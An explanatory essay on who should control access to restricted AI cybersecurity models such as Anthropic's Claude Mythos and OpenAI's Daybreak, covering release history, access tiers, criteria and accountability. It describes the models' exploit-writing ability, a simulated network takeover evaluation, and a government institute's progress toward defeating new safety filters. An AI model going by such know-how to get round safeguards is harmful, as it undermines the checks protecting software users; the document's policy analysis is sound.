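# Who should decide access to powerful AI models released only to a chosen group of companies and nonprofits

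## How the restricted release began and what has to be decided

Under controlled access, the developer of an artificial intelligence model lets only approved users run it, on set conditions, and keeps the model on its own servers or those of its cloud partners. The practice became publicly controversial on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale. The model could find flaws in software, and write the code to exploit them, better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic set up a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave access to a chosen group of companies and nonprofits so that they could repair important software before attackers got hold of anything similar.

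Anthropic made that choice itself, while in discussions with US officials. People have since argued about whether a private company should make such choices and, if not, who should.

### The launch of 7 April

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners. Four are large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), three make chips or networking equipment (NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), and two sell security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement does not name them. All of them could use the model only for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and open-source code for flaws or testing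 their own systems by attacking them.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days. It had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it wanted to release other models of the same ability, which it called "Mythos-class", once it had filters and monitoring to block or flag dangerous uses. It also suggested that an independent body spanning the public and private sectors might eventually be the right place for the work.

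The model found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's developers don't know about and so haven't fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a video library that many programs rely on. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

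Anthropic's researchers published a technical account the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of already patched flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The user's skill hardly seemed to matter. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model one evening to find a flaw that would let them run code on someone else's machine, and by morning it had produced a finished exploit.

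All of this came from a company with a model to sell. Simon Willison, a software developer with no part in the programme, noted on launch day that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to get people talking about it (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, Willison, 2026). He then looked for the OpenBSD repair and found it in OpenBSD's public records, dated 25 March and surrounded by code some 27 years old. He judged the restriction a reasonable trade-off.

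The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. That question was still open when Anthropic made its decision.

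### Why the same ability serves defence and attack

Carlini and colleagues describe the model's ability to break into computer systems, which Anthropic did not specifically train, as a by-product of general gains in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. They observe that the same gains make the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

To fix a flaw, a defender must first find it, and the surest way to show that it is real and urgent is to write code that exploits it. An attacker takes the same steps but doesn't fix the flaw. Even a finished patch can help an attacker, because it reveals the flaw, which remains in every copy of the program that hasn't been updated. Mythos Preview could also build exploits for flaws that were already public but not yet widely patched.

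A developer therefore has trouble releasing only the defensive half of the ability, but it has more control over who gets the model and when. Carlini and colleagues base their case for a limited release on timing. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge quantities of random input until something breaks. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster. Fuzzers did, but they are now a standard part of how defenders protect open-source code. The researchers expect language models to end up the same way, after a dangerous period in which attackers could gain the advantage if developers release models carelessly. The precedent is only suggestive, because a fuzzer finds crashes and a person must still work out how to exploit them, whereas Mythos Preview could do both.

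### From staged release to controlled access

Seven years earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest version because it worried about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) to about 1.5 billion. Between releases, OpenAI studied how people used each version. Meanwhile, four outside institutions worked with it on questions such as how terrorists might use the model and how well people can spot machine-written text. OpenAI negotiated the terms of these partnerships at length.

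This was a smaller precursor to Glasswing, with chosen partners, signed terms and a head start for people working on defences. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, although Solaiman and colleagues concede they would have struggled to see what a state-backed group was doing. They also report that students at two universities independently replicated GPT-2, which limited what withholding it could achieve.

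A staged release ends with the developer handing over the model as a file, which nobody can recall. The developer can also lose control before then. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI at first offered only through a hosted service. Someone leaked the model's weights 12 days later.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the alternative and set out a theory of it. He argued that a trained model is both information that can be copied and a tool that can be used, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. He divided the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who may run the model, for what purpose and with which abilities. The developer can build them into the model or apply them by vetting people before granting access. Controls on modification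 and reproduction stop users from undoing the use controls. They require the developer to withhold the weights, since anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its restrictions. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Approved users could reach it only through an online interface.

Partners use the Mythos models by sending requests to servers run by Anthropic or a cloud company (Amazon, Google or Microsoft), and they get back only the answers. Anthropic can inspect both the requests and the answers. When it launched its next models in June, it made it a rule to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. It can also switch off access at any moment, for one customer or for everyone.

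The model's answers are harder to control, because a user who asks for an exploit can pass the text on to others. In August, Anthropic began to offer a narrower kind of access that deals with part of this problem. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scheme in which customers use a security product that runs Mythos in the background and returns one kind of result, such as a suggested patch, and they can't ask the model for anything else. A hospital or a water company might need nothing more, so "access" can mean different things for different members of the same list.

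### From April to December 2026

The restricted release changed shape several times in its first eight months.

- March: Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, recounts how the model first came to light, through a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in public view by mistake. Shares in several security companies fell by 5% to 11%.
- 7 April: Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.
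- 2 June: In Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and noted that Anthropic declined to name the newcomers.
- 9 June: Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, with safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went only to Glasswing partners.
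- 12 June: The US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for all users, as it relates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
- 26 June to 1 July: A set of US organisations got Mythos 5 back first, with the government's approval. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, to what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described as a fragile truce.
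- 1 September: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on the same pattern, one for general use and one for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).
- 6 October: Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program, an application scheme for security users, into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest.
- November: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out, again as a single model in two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April price.

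The June pairing changed the question more than any other event on the list. In April, restricting access meant keeping the whole model from the public. Since June the public has had the model, and Anthropic restricts only its use without certain safeguards. Fable 5 had filters for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and copying the model's abilities into a rival. When a request triggered a filter, an older and weaker model answered instead, which happened on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. An accountant or a novelist would rarely notice the filters, but a security researcher would run into them constantly, and what the model can do for that researcher still depends on Anthropic's vetting.

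### The five parts of an access decision

In April Anthropic settled a whole set of matters at once. They come apart into five:

1. whether to restrict the model at all
2. whom to admit
3. in what order
4. on what conditions
5. how refusal, removal and appeal work

One body does not have to decide all five parts. Shevlane noted in 2022 that developers could outsource decisions about access, or governments could regulate those decisions, while the developer kept running the servers. A split is worth considering because the five parts require different knowledge and different degrees of independence from the developer.

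Deciding whether to restrict a model is mostly a matter of measuring what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. The developer has the model first and knows it best, and a government testing institute can check the developer's work. But testing a model on a simulated network gives an institute no particular insight into which electricity company should have it. The developer has a conflict of interest because it makes money by releasing the model. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5 with safeguards that it called robust enough. The testing may have finished that week, but an outsider had no good way to tell. The UK institute, in a brief first look, had already made progress towards a general method of defeating the new filters.

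Whoever chooses members needs to know which software everyone else depends on and to have some independence from the applicants. Anthropic knows much about the software, and in June it chose new members by how much damage an attack on their code could do. It is less independent, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also run the cloud platforms through which participants could reach the model. They were still reasonable choices, since any sensible list of critical software would start with companies like these, but their ties to Anthropic explain the appeal of an older proposal. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets a model early. The board was meant to support independent audits, in part because auditors would no longer fear losing access if they published criticism of the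 developer. It could judge applicants well even if it could not run hacking tests itself.

Applicants also want different things. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, distinguishes between governments that want to inspect a model, independent evaluators who want to test its safety, and defenders who want to use it on their own systems. A body that can judge well which defenders matter most might not know how much access an evaluator needs.

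The order of admission matters because a head start is temporary. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. The first group included few power, water and healthcare organisations. More joined with the second group eight weeks later, having lost a significant part of the head start the programme was meant to give them. Early entry also had lasting benefits. Under the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), existing Glasswing members kept their access and moved to the top tier without new approval for current models. A government's agencies can know which sectors are under attack, which would help it set the order, but that knowledge does not qualify it to decide its own place. It may want to be first itself. A US executive order of 2 June provides, as RUSI describes it, for a voluntary government preview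 of some models before any other "trusted partner" sees them.

Whoever runs the servers has to enforce the conditions on access, no matter who writes them. For example, the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) require by default that people be able to review the automated warnings about a user's activity. Amazon's Bedrock platform does not support that yet, so most organisations that use Claude through Bedrock cannot join the programme by that route. An outside board that wrote a monitoring rule would likewise depend on the developer and the cloud companies to carry it out and to report honestly on how it was going.

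Price is also a condition of access, though it is seldom discussed as one. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. JPMorganChase can easily afford that, but many of the maintainers who look after open-source programs, often as volunteers, cannot. For them, the credits and donations may have mattered more than formal admission.

If a user starts attacking someone else's network, whoever can see the logs has to cut that user off at once, and in practice that is the developer. An appeal needs time and a person who did not make the first decision. At present Anthropic handles both removals and reconsideration. It may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" when it sees activity that breaks its policies. An applicant it turns down may apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but the rules do not provide for an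 appeal to anyone else. Anthropic reviews each new applicant for the highest tier together with the US government, so an independent appeal would have to go to someone outside both.

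## The case for the developer deciding

In April Anthropic made nearly the whole access decision itself, and there are good reasons for a developer to keep that role. The developer knows the model better than any outsider. It can admit a user within days, monitor what the user does and cut off anyone who attacks other people's systems. It also takes the blame if something goes wrong. These advantages help more with running a programme than with choosing its members, and each proved limited during 2026.

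### What the developer knows and can do

It is often hard for outsiders to guess how a model will behave. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), for example, reports how often the company's models completed test requests for advanced hacking work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests. The lower of OpenAI's two levels of special access removes the filters around the model, but this raised the figure only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, completed 95.0%. An outside board that granted a professional tester the lower level might have thought it had solved the tester's problem, even though the model would complete barely more of these requests than before.

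A developer that understands a model's risks may still release it too freely. *After Mythos*, a commentary from the American policy group ARI, gives an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as an example. OpenAI rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk under a safety framework that it wrote and interpreted itself, then allegedly released the model without some of the safeguards that critics thought the rating required. ARI argues that such frameworks can be ambiguous enough for a company to prioritize release.

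Knowing the model doesn't help much in judging applicants either. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an identity-checking firm called Persona verifies each company that applies, and OpenAI then assesses whether the company is suitable. An outside body could also hire Persona to verify applicants.

Speed is the developer's clearest advantage. Many of Glasswing's partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced the programme, which a legislature or a new agency could hardly have arranged. But Anthropic moved fastest for the organisations it had already picked. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, yet ordinary security teams could not apply to use a Mythos model directly until 6 October, six months after the launch. Some of that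 delay came from work on safeguards, which would have held up whoever was in charge.

The developer's view of its users has gaps too. Anthropic has exempted some organisations from data storage on its Fable and Mythos models, so it can't search their past traffic. It lets those organisations use the Cyber Verification Program (CVP) for internal work on the same terms. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that when customers reach its models through another company's platform, it may know less about who they are and what they want the model for.

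The public would surely hold Anthropic responsible for an attack carried out with Mythos, which gives the company a strong reason to choose carefully who gets access. Legal costs are easier to pass on. As of August, the contract terms in OpenAI's application form for security users required a customer to cover what OpenAI owed third parties if someone broke the terms using the customer's login. The usual limits on the customer's liability did not apply. This gives customers a good reason to guard their accounts, but it also shifts part of the cost of admitting the wrong customer away from OpenAI.

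### How Anthropic's criteria changed

Anthropic began in April with a list of names and no published criteria. Open-source maintainers could apply for Mythos Preview through an existing scheme, Claude for Open Source, but the announcement gave other organisations no way to apply. Microsoft's inclusion was easy to understand, but it was less clear why Anthropic had picked CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as launch partners over their competitors.

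Anthropic said it chose the new members in the 2 June expansion because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic expanded the group after working for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

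An outsider can at least argue with a criterion like this one, though Anthropic didn't explain how it reached the estimate. A company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals passes easily, and a single hospital does not, however badly it needs help. Favouring reach is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with each organisation admitted, because one repair in shared code protects everyone who installs it. But an organisation's reach doesn't show whether it can make the repair. Anthropic wrote on the same day that the models could now find so many flaws that the main difficulty had become checking, disclosing and patching them.

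Narrower access began in August through products that return only finished results, and the test for it was much simpler. Any customer with an Enterprise subscription could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Anthropic's Claude Security, and nobody had to estimate how many people an attack might harm.

Published rules for direct access arrived on 6 October with the new CVP. That month's edition listed five things that could count against an applicant. Anthropic would consider:

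- whether the organisation's main business was defensive
- whether Anthropic could verify who it was and what it did
- the laws and conditions where it operated, including the risk that someone would divert the model's abilities or compel the organisation to hand over access
- whom the work ultimately served, with extra caution where an organisation mainly had military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers
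- how high a level of access it wanted

The list gave no weights, so an applicant couldn't have predicted the result from it, but a rejected company could use it to look for the reason. By December Anthropic had taken the list off the programme's page. The October and December rules also lack the appeal form that Anthropic offered in July, when the CVP covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. At that time, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* linked to the form and acknowledged that the company would sometimes turn down eligible applicants by mistake.

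### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

An applicant's tier matters because the filters on Anthropic's general models block most cybersecurity work, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges. Every tier includes the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but Anthropic relaxes the filters further at each higher tier. Much of the work in the upper two tiers is penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. A team that does this regularly is called a red team.

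| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, building detection tools, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
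| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Proof of a working red team or a professional testing business | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls | A second proof of identity at login; access keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and centrally managed devices with malware protection |
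| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand is causing delays | None |

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys.

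The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the kind of applicant. A company with its own red team must name the team's leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves every test in advance. It must also document its security programme, for instance with a recognised audit certificate or a scheme that has spent at least a year paying outsiders who report flaws. It must show the team's competence through professional certificates, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test. An established testing firm needs only one credential, such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been in business for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work.

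A third party can check much of this evidence, and Anthropic prefers links to public registers over screenshots or LinkedIn profiles. The decision therefore depends less on whom the company knows. But these requirements also favour people who work in organisations. An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and can then confirm that a reported flaw is real. Writing exploits requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for even if they write exploits professionally.

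Every administrator of an organisation's account counts towards its limit of 75 or 25 users. If the total goes over the limit, the whole organisation loses its CVP access until it removes someone. Only members of the team named in the application may join. An organisation that asks for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one while Anthropic reviews the rest of its request.

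Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access, the top tier. A new applicant must show that it has authority to attack such systems and say exactly what it can't do with Red Team Access, and the US government takes part in the review. Glasswing's existing members skipped this test, the strictest in the programme, even though Anthropic had chosen the first of them without published criteria. Anthropic had known these members for months and could judge them by their behaviour, which may be better evidence than a certificate. A competitor that has to apply from scratch could still reasonably call the exemption unfair.

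Approval covers only independent research into flaws and work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the models for its clients needs separate approval for each service. Its staff must run the models themselves and give clients only finished work. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products, but not yet for products that let customers instruct the model.

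Rejected applicants can reapply after a week, and existing members can lose their access. The December rules tie withdrawal to activity that breaks Anthropic's policies, which is a small improvement on October, when Anthropic simply reserved the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant".

### Weighing a user's value as well as the risk

Anthropic could have chosen users more systematically. Differential access, a framework researchers set out in 2025, starts from the idea that turning away a defender also carries a risk. Attackers may get a similar ability by stealing a model, building one or using an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and the defender will then have to face them without that ability. A developer that considers only how each applicant might misuse the model overlooks this risk.

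Under the framework, the developer first measures what the model can do and then decides what it wants to achieve by giving people access. Next it ranks possible users by how much other people's security depends on them and by their maturity, meaning how well they can use the model and keep it safe. The developer should promote the most harmless abilities widely, and might even give the model away. It should manage access to more dangerous abilities with identity checks and detailed controls. For the most dangerous, it should refuse everyone by default and let in a select few, including some defenders. Other defenders can benefit indirectly, for example if the developer tests their systems for them.

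Glasswing in April looks much like one of the framework's sample schemes, in which a small trusted group of especially important defenders looks for flaws in software that everyone uses. The later criteria each covered half of the framework's ranking. In June Anthropic selected mainly for importance, measured by how many people an attack could affect. The October rules test mainly for maturity, through certificates, secure devices and background checks. A small water company may be vital to its town but have no security staff. It would have fallen far short of 100 million people in June and couldn't produce a red team in October. It could probably get Defense Access, but it might have nobody to use it. Such a company would do better to have a capable security firm do the work, which the August products and the managed services in the CVP allow.

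The framework is less helpful on who should choose. It offers developers considerations to weigh and leaves them free to combine approaches. The outcome also depends largely on the developer's aim. A developer that wants to fix open-source code will put maintainers first, and one that wants to prevent power cuts will put electricity companies first. Two developers could both follow the method carefully and admit quite different groups.

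### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI tried to make the choice less personal. In February 2026, two months before Glasswing, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes as "an identity and trust-based framework". OpenAI decided to find out who was asking because the same request to find the flaws in a piece of code can come from the code's owner or from a thief, and its wording doesn't show which.

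On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding its access scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wanted to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access" by using clear, objective criteria, such as the identity checks that banks run on new customers, and automating them over time. It also thought that deciding centrally who may defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate, which is an argument for giving more people access as much as for choosing them differently.

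In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer requests, and released it first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next version would go first "to critical cyber defenders". TechCrunch's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* pointed out that he had earlier criticised Anthropic for gatekeeping.

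The scheme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and is open to individuals. Daybreak Red covers advanced testing and research into flaws, and only organisations can apply. Individuals must pass a government ID check, and since 1 September they have had to log in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Yubico, which makes such keys, adds in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that OpenAI was tightening its restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions.

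OpenAI no longer decides access by identity alone. It also weighs risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This last criterion resembles Anthropic's June criterion but has no number, and a passport check can't show whether an applicant meets it. To use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most capable security model, applicants need another approval in addition to Daybreak Red.

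Passing identity checks has also made less difference to access as the models have improved. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but only Red reduces refusals on the newer and stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher who has passed every identity check therefore gets the same version of that model as the general public. OpenAI occasionally makes exceptions for individuals, but they can't apply for one.

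The two companies began with different principles but now run similar programmes. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) had reported by June that they were converging. Both give individuals a lower tier, reserve the most dangerous work for organisations and require a special review for the highest level of access. OpenAI gives itself wider powers over members than Anthropic does. Under the August terms, it could suspend a customer without a refund, in its "sole discretion", to protect its services "or its business". OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the current application form, acknowledges that its checks won't prevent all misuse.

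This convergence is some evidence that the developers are responding to the same facts about the models. In April, OpenAI hoped to make admission automated and objective. That works reasonably well for the lower tier, but OpenAI found that it had to use judgement for the strongest models, so it matters who makes those decisions.

### The objection that the developer answers to no one outside

Many people object that a private company uses its own criteria and doesn't have to justify its decision to outsiders. ARI calls the decision to withhold Mythos responsible but stresses that it was voluntary. Little would compel the next developer to do the same. ARI concludes that the deployment of a dangerous model "should not rest on a developer's unilateral judgment".

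The objection also applies to the choice of members. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and Axios observes that they now also compete on access to models. A firm that Anthropic turns away may lose business to one that it admits. Calling infrastructure "critical" also involves a political judgement about whose hospitals and power stations count. An American company may think first of the infrastructure its American customers use.

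One reply is that somebody had to choose the early partners quickly in April, and no outside body had both the authority and the technical knowledge to do it. If Anthropic had waited for one, those partners would have lost some of their head start. This is a persuasive defence of the arrangement in April, but a weaker one in December, because the company had eight months in which it could have handed over some of the work.

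ARI's own remedies also leave the developer a large role. It wants independent experts to assess a dangerous model before release, and developers to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and energy companies have long had to show something similar. These measures would put an outside check on whether to restrict a model and how good its safeguards must be, but they wouldn't determine which electricity company should get access first. Anthropic could still choose who gets access even if it no longer had the final say on release.

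Another reply is that developers compete. In June OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI system can reproduce known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). A defender whom one company wrongly refuses can therefore apply to the other. But an attacker with a good cover story can do the same, so keeping attackers out depends on the less careful company. Competition also does little for people whom both companies exclude on the same grounds, such as independent exploit researchers.

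The published rules are probably the best answer to the charge that the developer chooses arbitrarily. A testing firm can now see what it needs to qualify and work towards it, which nobody could do in April. But Anthropic wrote the rules, applies them and has already removed parts of them, so an applicant can rely on them only as long as the company keeps them.

### How commercial interest bears on selection

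Anthropic sells the product it is rationing. This helps applicants in one respect, because every new member is a paying customer and a company that wants to grow has little reason to turn people away without cause. The greater danger is that it may admit applicants for its own convenience.

Price and paperwork favour large customers. The CVP isn't available on Anthropic's free plan, and the upper two tiers require an Enterprise plan or an account for building software on the models. Individuals on the cheapest paid plan must buy extra credits to use a Mythos model. However, none of the published criteria depends on how much an applicant spends, and OpenAI states that a purchase doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million for organisations that help secure open-source software, though this comes as credits for its own models.

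The sharper conflict concerns security companies, because Anthropic now competes with some of the firms it vets. On 21 August it put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its own scanning product, while also helping chosen partners build the model into theirs. In October, other companies that wanted to sell a similar scanner could only register their interest, because Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing applications for products. By December it was accepting applications for defensive products with tight limits on what customers could do. Anthropic had a plausible safety reason to start with a product whose design it controlled, but doing so also gave that product a head start, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

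### To whom Anthropic answers

Anthropic does have people above its managers. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes the arrangements in the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, the seven founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their holding company. Public shareholders will have almost no say. The founders lose their control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

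This structure could protect a cautious access policy. Investors who wanted Anthropic to sell Mythos to everyone couldn't outvote the founders or replace the directors the trust elects. But the structure protects a careless or self-serving policy from investors just as well. The trust is the most likely internal check, since its trustees have no direct shareholding. Its power over the board is poorly suited to correcting a single unfair refusal, though it could matter if the whole programme went wrong. The company can also amend the trust's powers.

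A developer will listen to a large customer that threatens to take its business elsewhere. The organisations most likely to object to admissions decisions are those without access, and they have the least leverage. The US government has more leverage than either group. Its export controls made Anthropic suspend two models in June, and it takes part in reviews for the top tier.

Courts can hold Anthropic to its contracts. A member that lost access could argue that it had broken no policy, since the December rules tie withdrawal to violations, but the words "sole discretion" would make that argument hard to win. A rejected applicant would have an even weaker case, because Anthropic never promised to admit everyone who met the listed requirements. In its guidance for in-house red teams and testing firms, it warns that matching a description "doesn't guarantee approval".

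## The case for a shared body of companies and nonprofits

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent third-party body might eventually be the "ideal home" for Glasswing's work. Unlike the developers, a shared body could judge applicants without also selling them the model. It could also judge each applicant once for all developers, so that testing firms wouldn't have to apply twice and attackers couldn't try one company after another.

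A single list would also make each mistake more serious, because a firm the body wrongly refused would have nowhere else to go. The case for such a body therefore depends heavily on who would sit on it and what would stop them from using their power for their own benefit.

### What became of Anthropic's suggestion

By December Anthropic had announced no such body. In April, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) described the handover as planned, though with no date, but Anthropic had said only "might". Anthropic was also writing about the security work in general and didn't say whether the new body would choose who could use the model. In October the company moved in the other direction by taking Glasswing's members into its own Cyber Verification Program. The US government, which reviews new applicants for the top tier, is the only outside institution known to have gained a formal role in choosing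 users.

There is no sign that Glasswing's partners got a vote on who else could use Mythos Preview, although Anthropic announced the project as a coalition of famous names. Anthropic says that in the first weeks the partners ran the model on a large scale, shared findings and working methods, and brought in third parties to sort the results. Anthropic worked with them before it expanded the programme in June, but it presented the criterion and the choice of new members as its own. A partner couldn't admit one of its suppliers, though it could presumably recommend one.

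*Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a post on an online forum, proposes a more formal role for the members. The major developers and the government would agree on one group to receive every new model two or three months early. Each member would regularly publish reports on whether it thought the model was safe. These reports would be advisory at first but would build a public record of which organisations judged models well. Later, a release might need the approval of a large majority of the group.

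A commenter on the post objected that established organisations would vouch for the group's members, so access would go to people who already had power and help them get more. A few months' head start is a large part of the time before the next model arrives. The commenter thought rotating the membership wouldn't help much, because the candidates would all resemble one another. The post's author replied that a developer can watch what a few dozen organisations do with a model far more easily than it can watch the whole public. That is a good answer to the worry about misuse, but the developer can't learn from members' requests which competitor the group should have invited.

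### The Linux Foundation's route to maintainers

One launch partner, the Linux Foundation, had a claim to represent people other than itself. It hosts Linux, Kubernetes, Node.js and many other open-source projects that companies everywhere build on, and two groups within it already work with the maintainers of such projects. Alpha-Omega pays for security work, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) brings companies and maintainers together on shared security projects. Of the $4 million that Anthropic gave away in April, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to these two groups, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, a separate nonprofit with its own large family of projects.

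Zemlin (2026), who runs the foundation, wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that the best security tools had been a luxury for organisations with large budgets and dedicated teams, while maintainers had to manage alone. He hoped the arrangement would give maintainers the new tools free, because he thought any cost would keep many of them from using the tools at all.

Alpha-Omega already has to ration something. It has a budget of just over $7 million a year, according to Alpha-Omega, and there are hundreds of thousands of open-source projects. Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply* sets out a twelve-week process that starts anew each quarter:

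- In the first month, a project fills in a short form. Any project with an approved open-source licence can apply, and so can a foundation that covers many projects.
- In the second month, the projects that fit the group's mission each work with one of its staff to write a full proposal. They must explain why the software is critical, what state its security is in, what the money should change and how they will measure success.
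- In the third month, Alpha-Omega decides and pays.

Recipients then publish monthly reports, along with blog posts at the beginning, middle and end of the work.

Some of this would suit an access programme well. Applicants know when they will get an answer, and outsiders can follow the results of each grant. The help in the second month may be the most useful part, because a volunteer who maintains important code might not know how to present a security case. A company applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access has to assemble its certificates and reports by itself.

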